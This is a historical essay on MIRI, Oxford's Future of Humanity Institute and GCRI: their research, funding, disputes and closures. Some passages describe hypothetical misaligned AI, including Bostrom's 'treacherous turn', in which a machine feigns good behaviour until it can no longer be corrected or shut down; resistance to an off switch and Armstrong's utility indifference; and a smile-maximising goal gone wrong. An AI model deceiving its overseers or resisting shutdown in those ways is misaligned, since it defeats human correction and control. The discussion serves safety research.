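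Muehlhauser's impression was that MIRI had published about as much Friendly AI research in 2013 as in all its previous years together. The earlier output was small, consisting by his own account of a few non-technical pieces, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three somewhat technical papers. He also admitted in MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2013) that he had found no numbers that measured what he cared about.

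### The argument with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Amodei

Karnofsky told Yudkowsky that the problem was too hard for a team Yudkowsky had trained himself, and that it needed a large academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky said he would be more enthusiastic about that idea if he could picture a world in which everyone knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had managed to build an ordinary AI five years earlier.

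They also disagreed about how to interest academics. Yudkowsky thought that MIRI had to turn each vague worry into an exact problem before anyone else could help, and that this was half the work or more. Amodei and Steinhardt thought a description in plain English would do, because academics are trained to make problems exact. Yudkowsky complained that people who invent schemes for safe AI hardly ever attack their own ideas the way computer security experts do. Karnofsky suggested that these inventors had not taken the subject seriously yet. His explanation seems the better one, and Amodei pointed out that Yudkowsky's examples all came from Friendly AI, a field with hardly anyone in it.

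One misunderstanding was about MIRI's best-known problem, the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an AI will only build a successor if it can prove that the successor's actions will be safe. If the successor also acts on proofs, the AI needs to know that whatever the successor proves is true. But a theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about itself in general, so the AI can seemingly trust only successors that reason in a weaker system than its own. Steinhardt had assumed that Yudkowsky saw this as a real, if minor, barrier to building safe AI. Yudkowsky replied that it might never come up. He valued the problem because it was precise enough for other people to work on, and he was puzzled that he found this so hard to get across.

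In another conversation the following January, which MIRI (2014) summarised, Steinhardt said cultural distance was a bigger difficulty than the arguments themselves. He would have started with badly engineered software and the spread of autonomous systems, which other computer scientists already recognised as problems.

The deepest disagreement in October was about statistics. According to the summary that MIRI (2014) published with everyone's approval, Steinhardt thought that statistical methods could be very robust and that logic-based approaches were unlikely to scale up to human-level AI. Yudkowsky distrusted any guarantee that relied on past behaviour, because a superintelligence would face situations unlike those in its tests. He imagined an AI with the goal of making people smile, which makes them happy until it is powerful enough to cover the world in smiling faces instead.

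Amodei and Steinhardt found this implausible, asking why an AI that understood people well enough to make them smile would have such a crude goal. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would understand the difference between that goal and the one its programmers intended, but the programmers would not have known which one they had given it. He added that failed predictions would correct an AI's false beliefs, but nothing similar would correct a wrong goal.

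This is a good argument for expecting goals to be harder to get right than beliefs, but a weaker one for proofs, since a proof would not show whether the programmers had chosen the right goal. Yudkowsky also misjudged where AI was heading. When he said that neural networks had lost, Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky replied that the newer kind of network was easier to interpret than the old ones. Neural networks became the basis of all the leading AI systems, and their inner workings remained hard to interpret.

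### Agent foundations and the digits of pi

MIRI set out its research programme, agent foundations, in a technical agenda at the end of 2014. The programme studies how an ideal agent should reason if it has limited computing power, is part of the world it reasons about, and can build or rewrite agents like itself. It includes logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has had time to check.

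Suppose somebody asks whether a certain digit of pi, so far along that no computer has reached it, is a 7. A probability of 10% seems sensible. But standard probability theory gives every provable statement a probability of 1 and every disprovable one a probability of 0. The definition of pi already settles the digit, so the theory allows only 0 or 1. In effect, it describes a reasoner who has finished all possible calculations. A reasoner who has not could start at 10%, but should change its answer if it finds a pattern in the digits or calculates the one in question.

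In September 2016 MIRI published *Logical Induction*, by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, which uses an imaginary market to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Each share is tied to a statement and pays one dollar if the statement is true, so a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. Every day a program that searches for proofs outputs new theorems, and the market sets new prices. The traders are all the computer programs that run reasonably fast. Garrabrant and his colleagues count the prices as good if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

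This condition gives the right probabilities for the digits of pi. Suppose the market has to price an endless series of digits, each too far along for anyone to calculate in time. If shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling for 8 cents, a trader could buy one every time. About a tenth of them would eventually pay a dollar, so the trader would make an average of 2 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. If the price stayed at 12 cents, selling would be just as profitable. The prices must therefore settle at 10 cents, as long as no fast program can find a pattern in the digits. Mathematicians believe there is no such pattern but have not proved it.

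The paper also gives a method for finding such prices. The method includes more of the possible traders as the days pass, limits how much each can lose, and combines them into one trader. It then searches for prices at which that trader can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. A standard theorem guarantees that such prices exist. If a class of theorems can be recognised quickly, the market eventually prices them near a dollar before their proofs arrive.

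Before this paper, it was not clear that any computable method could do all of this at once. The result is probably the best of the agent foundations programme, but the method is much too slow to use. Its guarantees also concern the long run, so they do not limit how wrong the prices may be on a particular day, and the method does not specify how an agent should act on the probabilities.

### Open Philanthropy's review

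Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker Karnofsky then directed, reviewed MIRI's research in 2016, before *Logical Induction* appeared. The reviewers wanted to know what one more researcher would add, so they asked MIRI to choose its five best results from the previous 18 months, with a preference for work by newer staff. Four were about logical uncertainty, and the fifth was about how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

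Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were Amodei, Steinhardt, Christiano and Christopher Olah. Two of them reviewed each of the four written results. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. MIRI had asked for the fifth result, logical induction, to be kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it after a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand why MIRI's agenda might matter. Everyone except the outside reviewers met for a day to compare impressions.

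The advisers concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. They found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", apart from a paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar that its outside reviewer admired. They compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. They also doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial for reducing the risk from AI, and agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

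Before the review began, MIRI's staff predicted that reviewers would probably not be impressed without much more discussion than there was time for, whether or not the research was good. They also considered logical induction more impressive than their earlier work. If their prediction was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence of how much progress MIRI had made. But outsiders would then have no practical way to judge that progress, and Open Philanthropy said it could see no compelling alternative to such reviews.

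The choice of advisers is open to question too. Amodei and Steinhardt had argued against MIRI's approach in 2013, and Christiano, the most optimistic of the four, had collaborated with the institute. But the outside academics were no more impressed than the advisers. The advisers' doubts about relevance also look stronger in 2026 than in 2016, because deep learning has kept advancing and companies have not built their systems on anything resembling agent foundations.

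Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after deciding against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It made the grant partly because it doubted its own judgment, since MIRI had worked on the subject for years when few others did and hardly anyone was qualified to assess it. Open Philanthropy also credited MIRI with being among the first to describe in detail how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, and with bringing other people into the field. It liked having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard methods. It also wanted to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

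It also thought MIRI's often undiplomatic communication had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem, and that some of them avoided safety work for fear of being associated with the institute. It worried, too, that only one recent recruit, Jessica Taylor, had much practical experience of machine learning.

In May 2016, MIRI announced a second programme, on machine learning, which Open Philanthropy hoped might be more useful. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI cut the programme back in July 2017 after Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire left and Andrew Critch went on leave.

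### Grants and cryptocurrency

MIRI grew steadily until 2016 and quickly after that. Its donations and grants rose by about 75% in 2013, helped by a single gift of about $525,000, according to the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review*. MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) reports that in 2014 the institute raised $1,237,557, published 14 technical papers and reports, and held only one workshop so that its researchers had time to write. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and at the end of 2016 it had seven research fellows and a budget of about $1.75 million.

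In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, much more than it had committed the year before. The *Timeline* connects this grant with the success of *Logical Induction*. Cryptocurrency was also rising fast in price, and many of MIRI's supporters owned some. The institute's fundraiser that December brought in more than $2.5 million, including $763,970 in Ether from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

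MIRI (2018) put its spending at $2.1 million for 2017 and $3.5 million for 2018, and expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. By the end of 2019 it had about 30 employees. Its largest grant from Open Philanthropy, $7.7 million over two years, came in February 2020. Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, supplied $1.46 million of it. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave cryptocurrency worth about $15.6 million, and Buterin gave about $4.4 million more. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given the institute over $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

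### Research that MIRI did not publish

Much of this money paid for research that MIRI did not publish. MIRI (2017) announced that it was starting to explore new research directions. In November 2018 Soares wrote that the institute would keep most of its results private unless it specifically decided to release them. He feared that a better understanding of intelligence could help people build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to make it safe. He also wanted his researchers to follow ideas without stopping to explain them.

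In the 2013 conversation, Muehlhauser had already raised the possibility that somebody would use Friendly AI research to build an unsafe system, and that MIRI would therefore have to do much of it in private. Yudkowsky had estimated that only a tenth of the work would concern the AI's goals, and that the rest would be building the AI itself to an unusually strict standard. If he was right, MIRI could not publish most of its safety research without helping everyone else build AI.

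MIRI continued to publish some work. In the same month as the announcement, Garrabrant and Abram Demski published *Embedded Agency*, an illustrated introduction to the problems of agents that are part of their own environment. Edward Kmett, a well-known programmer who joined in 2018, said his own work would remain open.

The policy made the institute even harder to assess than it had been in 2016, when Open Philanthropy said that it would probably need a clearer case for the research, or some other new benefit, before renewing its support after two years. Open Philanthropy still made its 2019 grant of $2.1 million and its larger 2020 grant while the policy was in force. A committee that also decided on support for other effective altruist organisations set the 2019 amount. Ordinary donors gave less, and MIRI's year-end fundraiser fell from $951,817 in 2018 to $601,120 in 2019. The institute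 listed the privacy of its research among several reasons, along with lower cryptocurrency prices.

In December 2020 Bourgon, by then chief operating officer, reported that the research directions MIRI had begun in 2017 were progressing more slowly than it had expected. Yudkowsky and Soares no longer had enough hope in them to keep them as the institute's main effort. Because MIRI had published so little of the work, nobody outside could tell whether the ideas were bad or the institute had given up too soon. Nobody can say whether the secrecy prevented any harm.

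### From research to advocacy

After 2020 MIRI's leaders became openly pessimistic. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay on why he expected attempts to control a superintelligence to fail. ChatGPT appeared that November, and politicians and journalists who had ignored the subject began to ask about it. In March 2023 Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that governments should shut down development worldwide of the most advanced AI. The same year Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president.

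In January 2024 Bourgon announced that MIRI's priorities would be policy first, public communication second and technical research third. The institute now thought it extremely unlikely that research would make superintelligence safe in time, so it wanted governments to agree to halt its development. In the same announcement, MIRI described its focus on agent foundations from 2013 as one in a series of strategies, following community building from about 2006 to 2012.

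MIRI had given up outreach in 2013 partly because it doubted that doing more would achieve much, and because universities could do it better. By 2024 the audience was much larger, and hardly any established organisation was asking for a complete halt. One reader who welcomed MIRI's announcement wondered whether people recruited for their technical knowledge would have the skills for policy and outreach. The institute hired other people for this work, and in 2024 it set up a team to study technical questions of governance, the kind of work it had once meant to leave mostly to Oxford and Cambridge.

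Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in a September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A 2026 copy of MIRI's staff page on the Longterm Wiki, a reference site about AI risk, lists a staff writer, a technical governance researcher, and people whose job is given only as "Research", including Fallenstein, who became a research fellow in 2014.

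## The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, 2005 to 2024

When MIRI gave up most of its outreach in 2013, it expected Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to explain AI risk to academics and officials. FHI was part of a famous university, and its director, Nick Bostrom, was finishing a book on superintelligence. But FHI had started as a three-year project, and its main subject at first was human enhancement.

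Most of the evidence about FHI comes from people who worked there. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the institute's final report. Sandberg was one of its first researchers and stayed until the end, and he warned readers that his account would be neither unbiased nor complete. The fullest outside account is *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), by a journalist who interviewed many former staff and a few critics. The university answered his detailed questions only with a short general statement.

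### A three-year project

In 2005 James Martin, who had made his fortune in information technology and written more than 100 books, gave Oxford more than £70 million. It was the largest gift in the university's history up to then, and a small part of it paid for FHI. Bostrom, then a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, had heard from another philosopher, Julian Savulescu, that Martin wanted to fund research on the future, and had made his case to the university's development office. Bostrom told Ough that there had been no single turning point, although staff liked to tell a story about a dinner at which he won Martin over.

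The money was enough for Bostrom and three researchers. One of them, Anders Sandberg, started in January 2006. He was a Swedish neuroscientist who, like Bostrom, belonged to the Extropians mailing list. The group worked in Littlegate House, an office building they shared with a centre for practical ethics.

FHI's first big project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. It dealt with the ethics of using drugs and other technology to improve human abilities, and the Oxford researchers covered thinking and memory. The subject suited them, since Bostrom and Sandberg were both transhumanists. But Sandberg admits that they also did less relevant research to pay the bills and felt obliged to write papers other academics would recognise. He quotes a LessWrong commenter who complained that FHI had to "chase academic funding pots" because it had so little unrestricted money.

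Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI's researchers produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and book chapters, and five books. The Singularity Institute had a staff of similar size a few years later but published far less in academic journals. It depended on donors who already cared about AI, so it could ignore what academics wanted, whereas FHI had to satisfy grant-makers and appointment panels.

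FHI also did work that no grant required. Overcoming Bias began as a group blog connected with the institute, where Robin Hanson was a research associate. In 2007 FHI held a workshop on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software closely enough for the software to think.

### How AI became the main subject

In 2008 FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks, and Bostrom and Milan Ćirković published a book of essays on the same subject. Specialists on asteroids, nuclear war and nanotechnology had rarely thought of themselves as colleagues, and Sandberg regards the conference as a milestone in turning them into an academic community. AI was only one of several topics. Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke, and participants in a workshop on existential risk filled in a survey about how likely they thought various disasters were.

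Over the next three years, FHI moved most of its effort to AI. Philosophers arguing about human enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and the staff thought another paper on it would achieve little. In 2009, Bostrom had begun a book about existential risks in general, and its chapter on AI kept growing.

FHI held its first conference specifically about AI, the Winter Intelligence Conference, in January 2011. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the new company DeepMind, gave a talk, and Bostrom's early manuscript circulated among the guests. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong as a technical safety researcher that year, and Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, also joined. In 2012 FHI hired Daniel Dewey, who later reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy.

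In a 2010 technical report for FHI, Armstrong had already proposed an answer to Omohundro's argument about the off switch. His method, utility indifference, changes how the machine scores outcomes so that being switched off scores exactly as high as continuing to run. The machine then has no reason either to resist being switched off or to provoke its operators into doing it. But it also has no reason to keep the switch working, as Armstrong and three MIRI researchers pointed out in a 2015 paper.

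In 2012 Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published a paper on a confined AI that only answers questions, similar to the tool AI that Karnofsky proposed that year. They thought such a system might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still dangerous. FHI and MIRI worked on similar subjects and sometimes shared authors, although FHI's researchers wrote more for philosophers and MIRI's more for mathematicians.

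FHI held a second winter conference in December 2012, alongside the annual meeting of researchers trying to build artificial general intelligence. In September 2013 it hosted a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the keynote. FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped start a centre for the study of existential risk at Cambridge in 2012.

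### Who paid

Sandberg says that between 2005 and 2016 about 60% of FHI's money came from the Oxford Martin School, which managed Martin's gift, 20% from the insurance company Amlin, and 20% from private donors.

| Source | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Martin School, first grant and extensions | £1.3 million | 2006–2012 |
| Martin School, programme on future technology | £1.2 million | 2012–2014 |
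| A private donor, for the same programme | £225,000 | 2012–2014 |
| Amlin | £0.9 million | 2013–2016 |
| Private individuals | £760,000 | Before 2016 |
| Future of Life Institute, grants to FHI researchers | $1.8 million | 2015 |
| European Research Council | €2 million | After *Superintelligence* |
| Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million | 2017 |
| Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million | 2018 |

The first five rows total £4.2 million to £4.4 million, depending on whether the £225,000 is part of the £760,000. That is roughly £400,000 a year, close to the Singularity Institute's budget around 2010. Sandberg's percentages seem to cover only these five rows, since they leave no share for the European Union's money or the 2015 grants. FHI therefore depended somewhat less on Martin and more on ordinary research grants than the percentages suggest.

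In return for Amlin's money, FHI had to work on insurance. Insurers often relied on the same few mathematical models of disasters, so one mistake in a model could hurt all of them at once. FHI's researchers studied this danger and produced a scoring system for it in 2015. Sandberg found the project fascinating but thought it was not a natural fit for the institute.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was the largest donation in the history of the Faculty of Philosophy, and about three times what FHI had received from Martin, Amlin and private donors in its first decade. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had given FHI over $20 million, according to the EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. But a large part of the 2018 money remained unspent, because the faculty had few people to handle hiring and later stopped FHI from hiring at all.

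### *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's chapter grew into a book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014. A study group at FHI discussed the drafts and also wrote several papers. Many of the ideas were already familiar to readers of Good, Yudkowsky and Omohundro. Bostrom organized them, named those that had no names, and presented them in a form that a university press would publish.

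Bostrom wrote Good's intelligence explosion as a formula in which a system's rate of improvement equals the effort and skill applied to improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. While people do all the work, the effort and skill applied grow slowly. Once the system does most of the work itself, they grow with its ability. If the difficulty stays the same, ability then grows exponentially, and it can level off only if each improvement becomes harder fast enough. Bostrom thought an explosive rise was likely once machines came close to human ability. The formula shows what the disagreement is about, but it cannot settle it because nobody had measured the difficulty.

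Bostrom also described a "treacherous turn", in which a machine with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and stops pretending once its makers can no longer correct it or shut it down. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how a system will act once it is powerful, and a bad system may pass more tests as it becomes cleverer. This is a serious objection to Karnofsky's recommendation to learn by trial and error. But it assumes that the machine understands its situation and plans far ahead, so tests on less capable systems could still be informative.

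Bostrom's *Superintelligence* sorts safeguards into two groups. Some limit what a machine can do, by confining it, for example, or shutting it down when it trips an alarm. Bostrom expected these to help only for a while. Others shape the machine's goals, either directly, by writing them down, or indirectly, by telling it to work out what people would want on reflection, as Yudkowsky had suggested in 2004. Bostrom thought the indirect approach more promising, though he had no working method for either.

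Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a *New York Times* bestseller. Elon Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised it, and Sam Altman, who later ran OpenAI, called it the best thing he had seen on AI risk. None of the three was an AI researcher, and AI researchers were divided. In October 2015 Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee.

Russell endorsed the book warmly. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed it in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2015 and doubted that greater intelligence would bring almost unlimited power. He also thought that Bostrom exaggerated how hard it would be to make a machine behave ethically. Davis suggested telling the machine to do nothing that a list of admirable dead people would have seriously disapproved of. The machine would have read their biographies, and it could not manipulate them because they were dead. This proposal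 shows how a machine could know what people value, but not how to make it care, which was the difficulty Bostrom had in mind. Language models have since followed loosely worded instructions much better than Bostrom's examples suggest, however.

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, criticized the book's evidence about timing. Bostrom had relied partly on a survey he ran with Vincent Müller, another FHI researcher, in which the median respondent gave an even chance of human-level AI by between 2040 and 2050. But many respondents had been at conferences on the theory of AI or on general AI, and were presumably more interested in the prospect than most. In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the main American AI society when superintelligence would arrive. Of the 80 who answered, 67.5% said in more than 25 years and 25% said never. Russell and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist,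 replied that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being near. They were right, but Etzioni's criticism of the survey was also fair, and timing matters a good deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on the problem now.

One of the most detailed objections came from inside FHI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that companies would have little need for a single machine with goals of its own. They could instead build many AI services with limited jobs, including developing better AI. Sandberg thinks Drexler anticipated much of what happened with language models. Seth Baum, who runs another research institute on catastrophic risk, told Ough that AI seemed to be heading towards many systems, and that Bostrom's picture of a single machine taking over the world looked outdated. But he thought it harsh to call the picture a mistake, since Bostrom wrote when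 there was little AI to look at and the technology might change direction again. Companies have also been turning language models into agents, which makes Drexler's prediction less secure than it first looked.

The book's practical effect is harder to judge. It brought FHI money, staff and attention, but it may also have encouraged some people to build the technology it warned about. Ough raises the possibility that Altman and others would have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly, though there is no good way to measure the book's influence on them.

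### The Governance of AI Program

In 2013, before the book came out, Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a mathematical model of a race between several teams to build advanced AI. Each team can go faster by taking less care, and the first to finish wins everything. The less careful the winner has been, the more likely a disaster is. In this model, adding more teams raises the risk. Letting teams know how well their rivals are doing can also raise it, because a team that knows it is slightly behind is tempted to take less care. The model leaves out much of what real companies and governments do, but it shows why a technical solution might not be enough, since developers would still have to take the time to use it.

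Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up the Governance of AI Program and published its research agenda in 2018. That year the programme also published Jeffrey Ding's report on China's AI industry, in which he disputed several common beliefs about competition with the United States. A workshop in 2017 led to a widely read report, by people from many organisations, on how criminals and governments might misuse AI. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues later proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity.

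These subjects were easier for officials to use than arguments about superintelligence, and the programme grew into FHI's largest team. In 2021 the team left Oxford to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions.

FHI had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, plus interns and visitors. A floor plan from October 2019 shows Littlegate House at its most crowded. Many of these people worked in teams on biological risks, ethics and the very distant future rather than on AI. In 2018 Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician, started a Research Scholars Programme that gave young researchers two years to find a subject.

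FHI deliberately kept turnover high. Because the university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, FHI offered contracts of two or three years and renewed perhaps 30% of them. Some of those who left did important work elsewhere. Ough mentions that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano, after spending time at FHI, helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training language models on people's judgments of their answers. FHI did not develop the method, but it deserves some credit for encouraging them.

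### The freeze

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. The faculty occasionally allowed exceptions after negotiation, but FHI could not replace most of the people who left. By June 2022 it had shrunk to its 2017 size. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, according to the institute's closing statement on its website. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university technician who wanted Hammond's computer back. The institute closed on 16 April.

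Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He says FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend one small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. Bureaucracy also prevented at least one useful project. Jan Kulveit had led a successful effort to forecast the spread of Covid-19 and found a donor who would pay to extend it worldwide. But part of the money would have gone to outside software engineers, and the university found it too complicated to accept.

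Other people who worked at FHI thought it had caused much of the trouble itself. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that in his time it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He said he solved most of the problems by meeting the faculty's chief administrator once a month to explain what FHI wanted to do. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* adds some minor lapses from later years. Staff travelled without filling in risk assessments, and the faculty kept paying for a visitor's SIM card because somebody forgot to cancel it.

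Cotton-Barratt resigned in August 2021. In his resignation letter, he praised Bostrom's ideas but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly, communicated too little with his staff, and put his own research before the institute's relations with the university. The letter eventually reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought the letter was well meant but said it had set FHI back by about a year. FHI also asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more independence, and staff told Ough that this was badly received.

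Sandberg concedes part of this case. He writes that FHI did not invest enough in university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would receive its messages, and kept its informal habits after it had grown too large for them. He does not discuss Bostrom's management directly, although a director is normally responsible for all three.

### The old email

In January 2023, Émile Torres, a critic of the movement around FHI, found an email that Bostrom had sent to the Extropians list in 1996, when he was 23. In it, Bostrom wrote a crude sentence claiming that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and said he liked the sentence and thought it was true. He also used a racial slur to show how he expected others to hear such a claim. Bostrom expected Torres to publish the email, so he published it himself with an apology in which he called the email disgusting and completely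 repudiated it.

In his apology, Bostrom wrote that unequal access to education and health care could cause differences in ability between groups, and that he was no expert on whether genes played any part. Some academics thought this evasive. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Oxford shuts down institute run by Elon Musk-backed philosopher*. The university suspended him during an investigation, and he could not contact his colleagues or work for FHI. In August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

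The email cannot have caused the freeze, which began more than two years before anyone outside the old mailing list was discussing the email. In the online discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, someone Oxford had consulted about FHI's future also recalled that relations were already highly dysfunctional before the controversy. But the suspension left FHI without a director for about seven months while it was looking for a way out of the freeze. The staff had considered appointing a separate chief executive, moving to the physics department, or leaving Oxford.

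### Oxford's reasons

Oxford has given very little explanation. In its statement to Ough, the university said it regularly reviews how it organises research and recognised FHI's important contribution to the field. Bostrom says the university told him it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Oxford has not contradicted him. Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, and several staff associated his arrival with worsening relations. He declined to comment.

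The university's stated reason is believable but incomplete. Sandberg himself says the faculty had too few administrators to spend the 2018 grant, and FHI kept making unusual requests of them. It hired people who were not philosophers, and its staff cared more about whether an idea might be useful than about publishing in leading philosophy journals. But lack of capacity does not explain why the faculty also stopped FHI from raising money, some of which could presumably have paid for more administrators.

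The best comparison is the Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in the same faculty and was still open when FHI closed, so the faculty was willing to house people who cared about the distant future. Ough describes the Global Priorities Institute as less eccentric and easier for academics to understand. It may have survived because its staff had better manners, because its research was more conventional, or both.

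Not everyone outside the faculty regretted the decision. One participant in the same online discussion sympathised with Oxford because some of FHI's later papers seemed to him more like campaigning than research. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar at FHI, told Ough that much of its work was of low quality, and that Bostrom's stubbornness suited a philosopher better than the head of a politically exposed institute. Baum, by contrast, said FHI had backed up its fame with years of serious work.

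Ough's account also calls for some caution, because he relied heavily on former staff and because Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest donor, also funded the magazine that published his article. Still, he reported the staff's complaints about Bostrom in detail, and those complaints match what Sandberg admitted. Neither account includes the faculty's view of what went wrong.

Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a new laboratory for big-picture thinking about AI in the same faculty, with entirely different staff. Sandberg moved to a new institute in Stockholm, and Armstrong co-founded a company that is trying to build safe AI. By 2025 Toby Ord, who had been at FHI almost from the start, was working with several former colleagues at Forethought, an independent charity in Oxford that studies the transition to superintelligent AI.

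## Institutes founded in 2011 and 2012: GCRI and the Cambridge centre

While FHI was turning towards AI, two more institutes on catastrophic risk opened, one in the United States and one at Cambridge University. Both existed by the end of 2012, but in spring 2015 they still had only one full-time researcher between them. Counting institutes therefore makes the early field look larger than it was.

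### A think tank without an office

Seth Baum and Tony Barrett came from risk analysis, the study of how likely harmful events are, how much damage they would do, and which precautions are worth taking. According to GCRI's *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor*, the idea for an institute came from a conversation they had at the Society for Risk Analysis's 2010 annual meeting. They launched the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011.

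A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked Baum why he had not joined an existing institute. Baum (2015) replied that he and Barrett knew of none that could study all the risks together with rigorous risk analysis. Studying the risks together is useful in practice because a precaution against one catastrophe can make another more likely. For example, nuclear explosives might deflect an asteroid, but a programme to build them could increase the risk of war. Baum used "global catastrophic risk" for catastrophes that could do major permanent harm, which is close to what Bostrom meant by existential risk.

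GCRI had no university backing and no central office. It was a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that handled its administration for a 6.5% overhead charge, according to GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018). Baum said that a small base of regular funding kept the institute running.

In March 2015 Baum was GCRI's only full-time employee. A few other people were paid to work part-time, and some academics contributed as part of their own jobs. For several years through 2018, GCRI ran on $100,000 to $150,000 a year. FHI and MIRI each had about $1.1 million a year when Open Philanthropy surveyed the field early on. Baum often took much less than the market rate, and the other two leaders, Barrett and Robert de Neufville, spent most of their time on jobs elsewhere.

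Baum gave several explanations for the small budget. Donors tend to give large sums to organisations that are already large. American government agencies preferred risks that seemed more probable and less speculative. Most donors who cared about global catastrophes wanted to fund work on a particular one, while GCRI specialised in comparing them. He also admitted that he had not always been a capable fundraiser, and in 2015 he had said that GCRI's biggest mistake was taking on an unfocused mix of projects.

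These are one director's explanations, but some evidence supports the point about what donors wanted. In 2018 GCRI asked for $1.5 million so that its three leaders could work full-time for three years. It then received $250,000 from Gordon Irlam, who gave the money specifically for work on AI.

### A survey of projects to build general AI

Some useful research needed little more than one person's time and an internet connection. In November 2017 Baum finished GCRI's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, for which he tried to find every active project in the world that was trying to build AI able to reason across a wide range of subjects. Nobody had published such a survey before. Baum went through 11 technical surveys, eight years of the field's journal, seven years of conference proceedings and two online lists, then searched the web for anything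 they had missed. He recorded each project's size, country, type of institution and stated goals, whether it had military connections or published its code, and how much it engaged with safety.

Baum found 45 projects in 30 countries. Most were in companies or universities, and almost all were in the United States or countries allied with it. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic project based in Switzerland. All six Chinese projects were small, though some belonged to organisations that could expand them quickly.

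Most of the projects were not active on safety. Baum noticed a group of academic projects that aimed to advance knowledge and did nothing about safety, and a group of corporate projects that said they wanted to benefit humanity and did engage with safety issues. He thought there was a good chance of getting projects to cooperate, because many had compatible goals and shared staff or parent organisations. But he worried that companies would put profit before safety.

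The survey is better evidence of the projects' locations than of their goals. Baum used only public information, and most companies did not mention profit as a goal, although many presumably had it. A company can also write about safety without doing much about it. Baum treated his count of 45 projects as a minimum, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed many that he had missed. Even so, his survey gave officials a list of the organisations whose behaviour they might need to influence, which the theoretical writing on superintelligence did not provide.

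### GCRI after 2018

GCRI's team was largest in 2021 and 2022, when it had five people. By the end of 2023 only its two founders remained, and in late 2024 Barrett took a job at the US Department of Homeland Security, leaving Baum as the only member of the core team. In GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), Baum took full responsibility for the institute's small size and wrote that he had considered closing it. He kept it going because he still thought somebody independent should compare the risks and look for connections between them.

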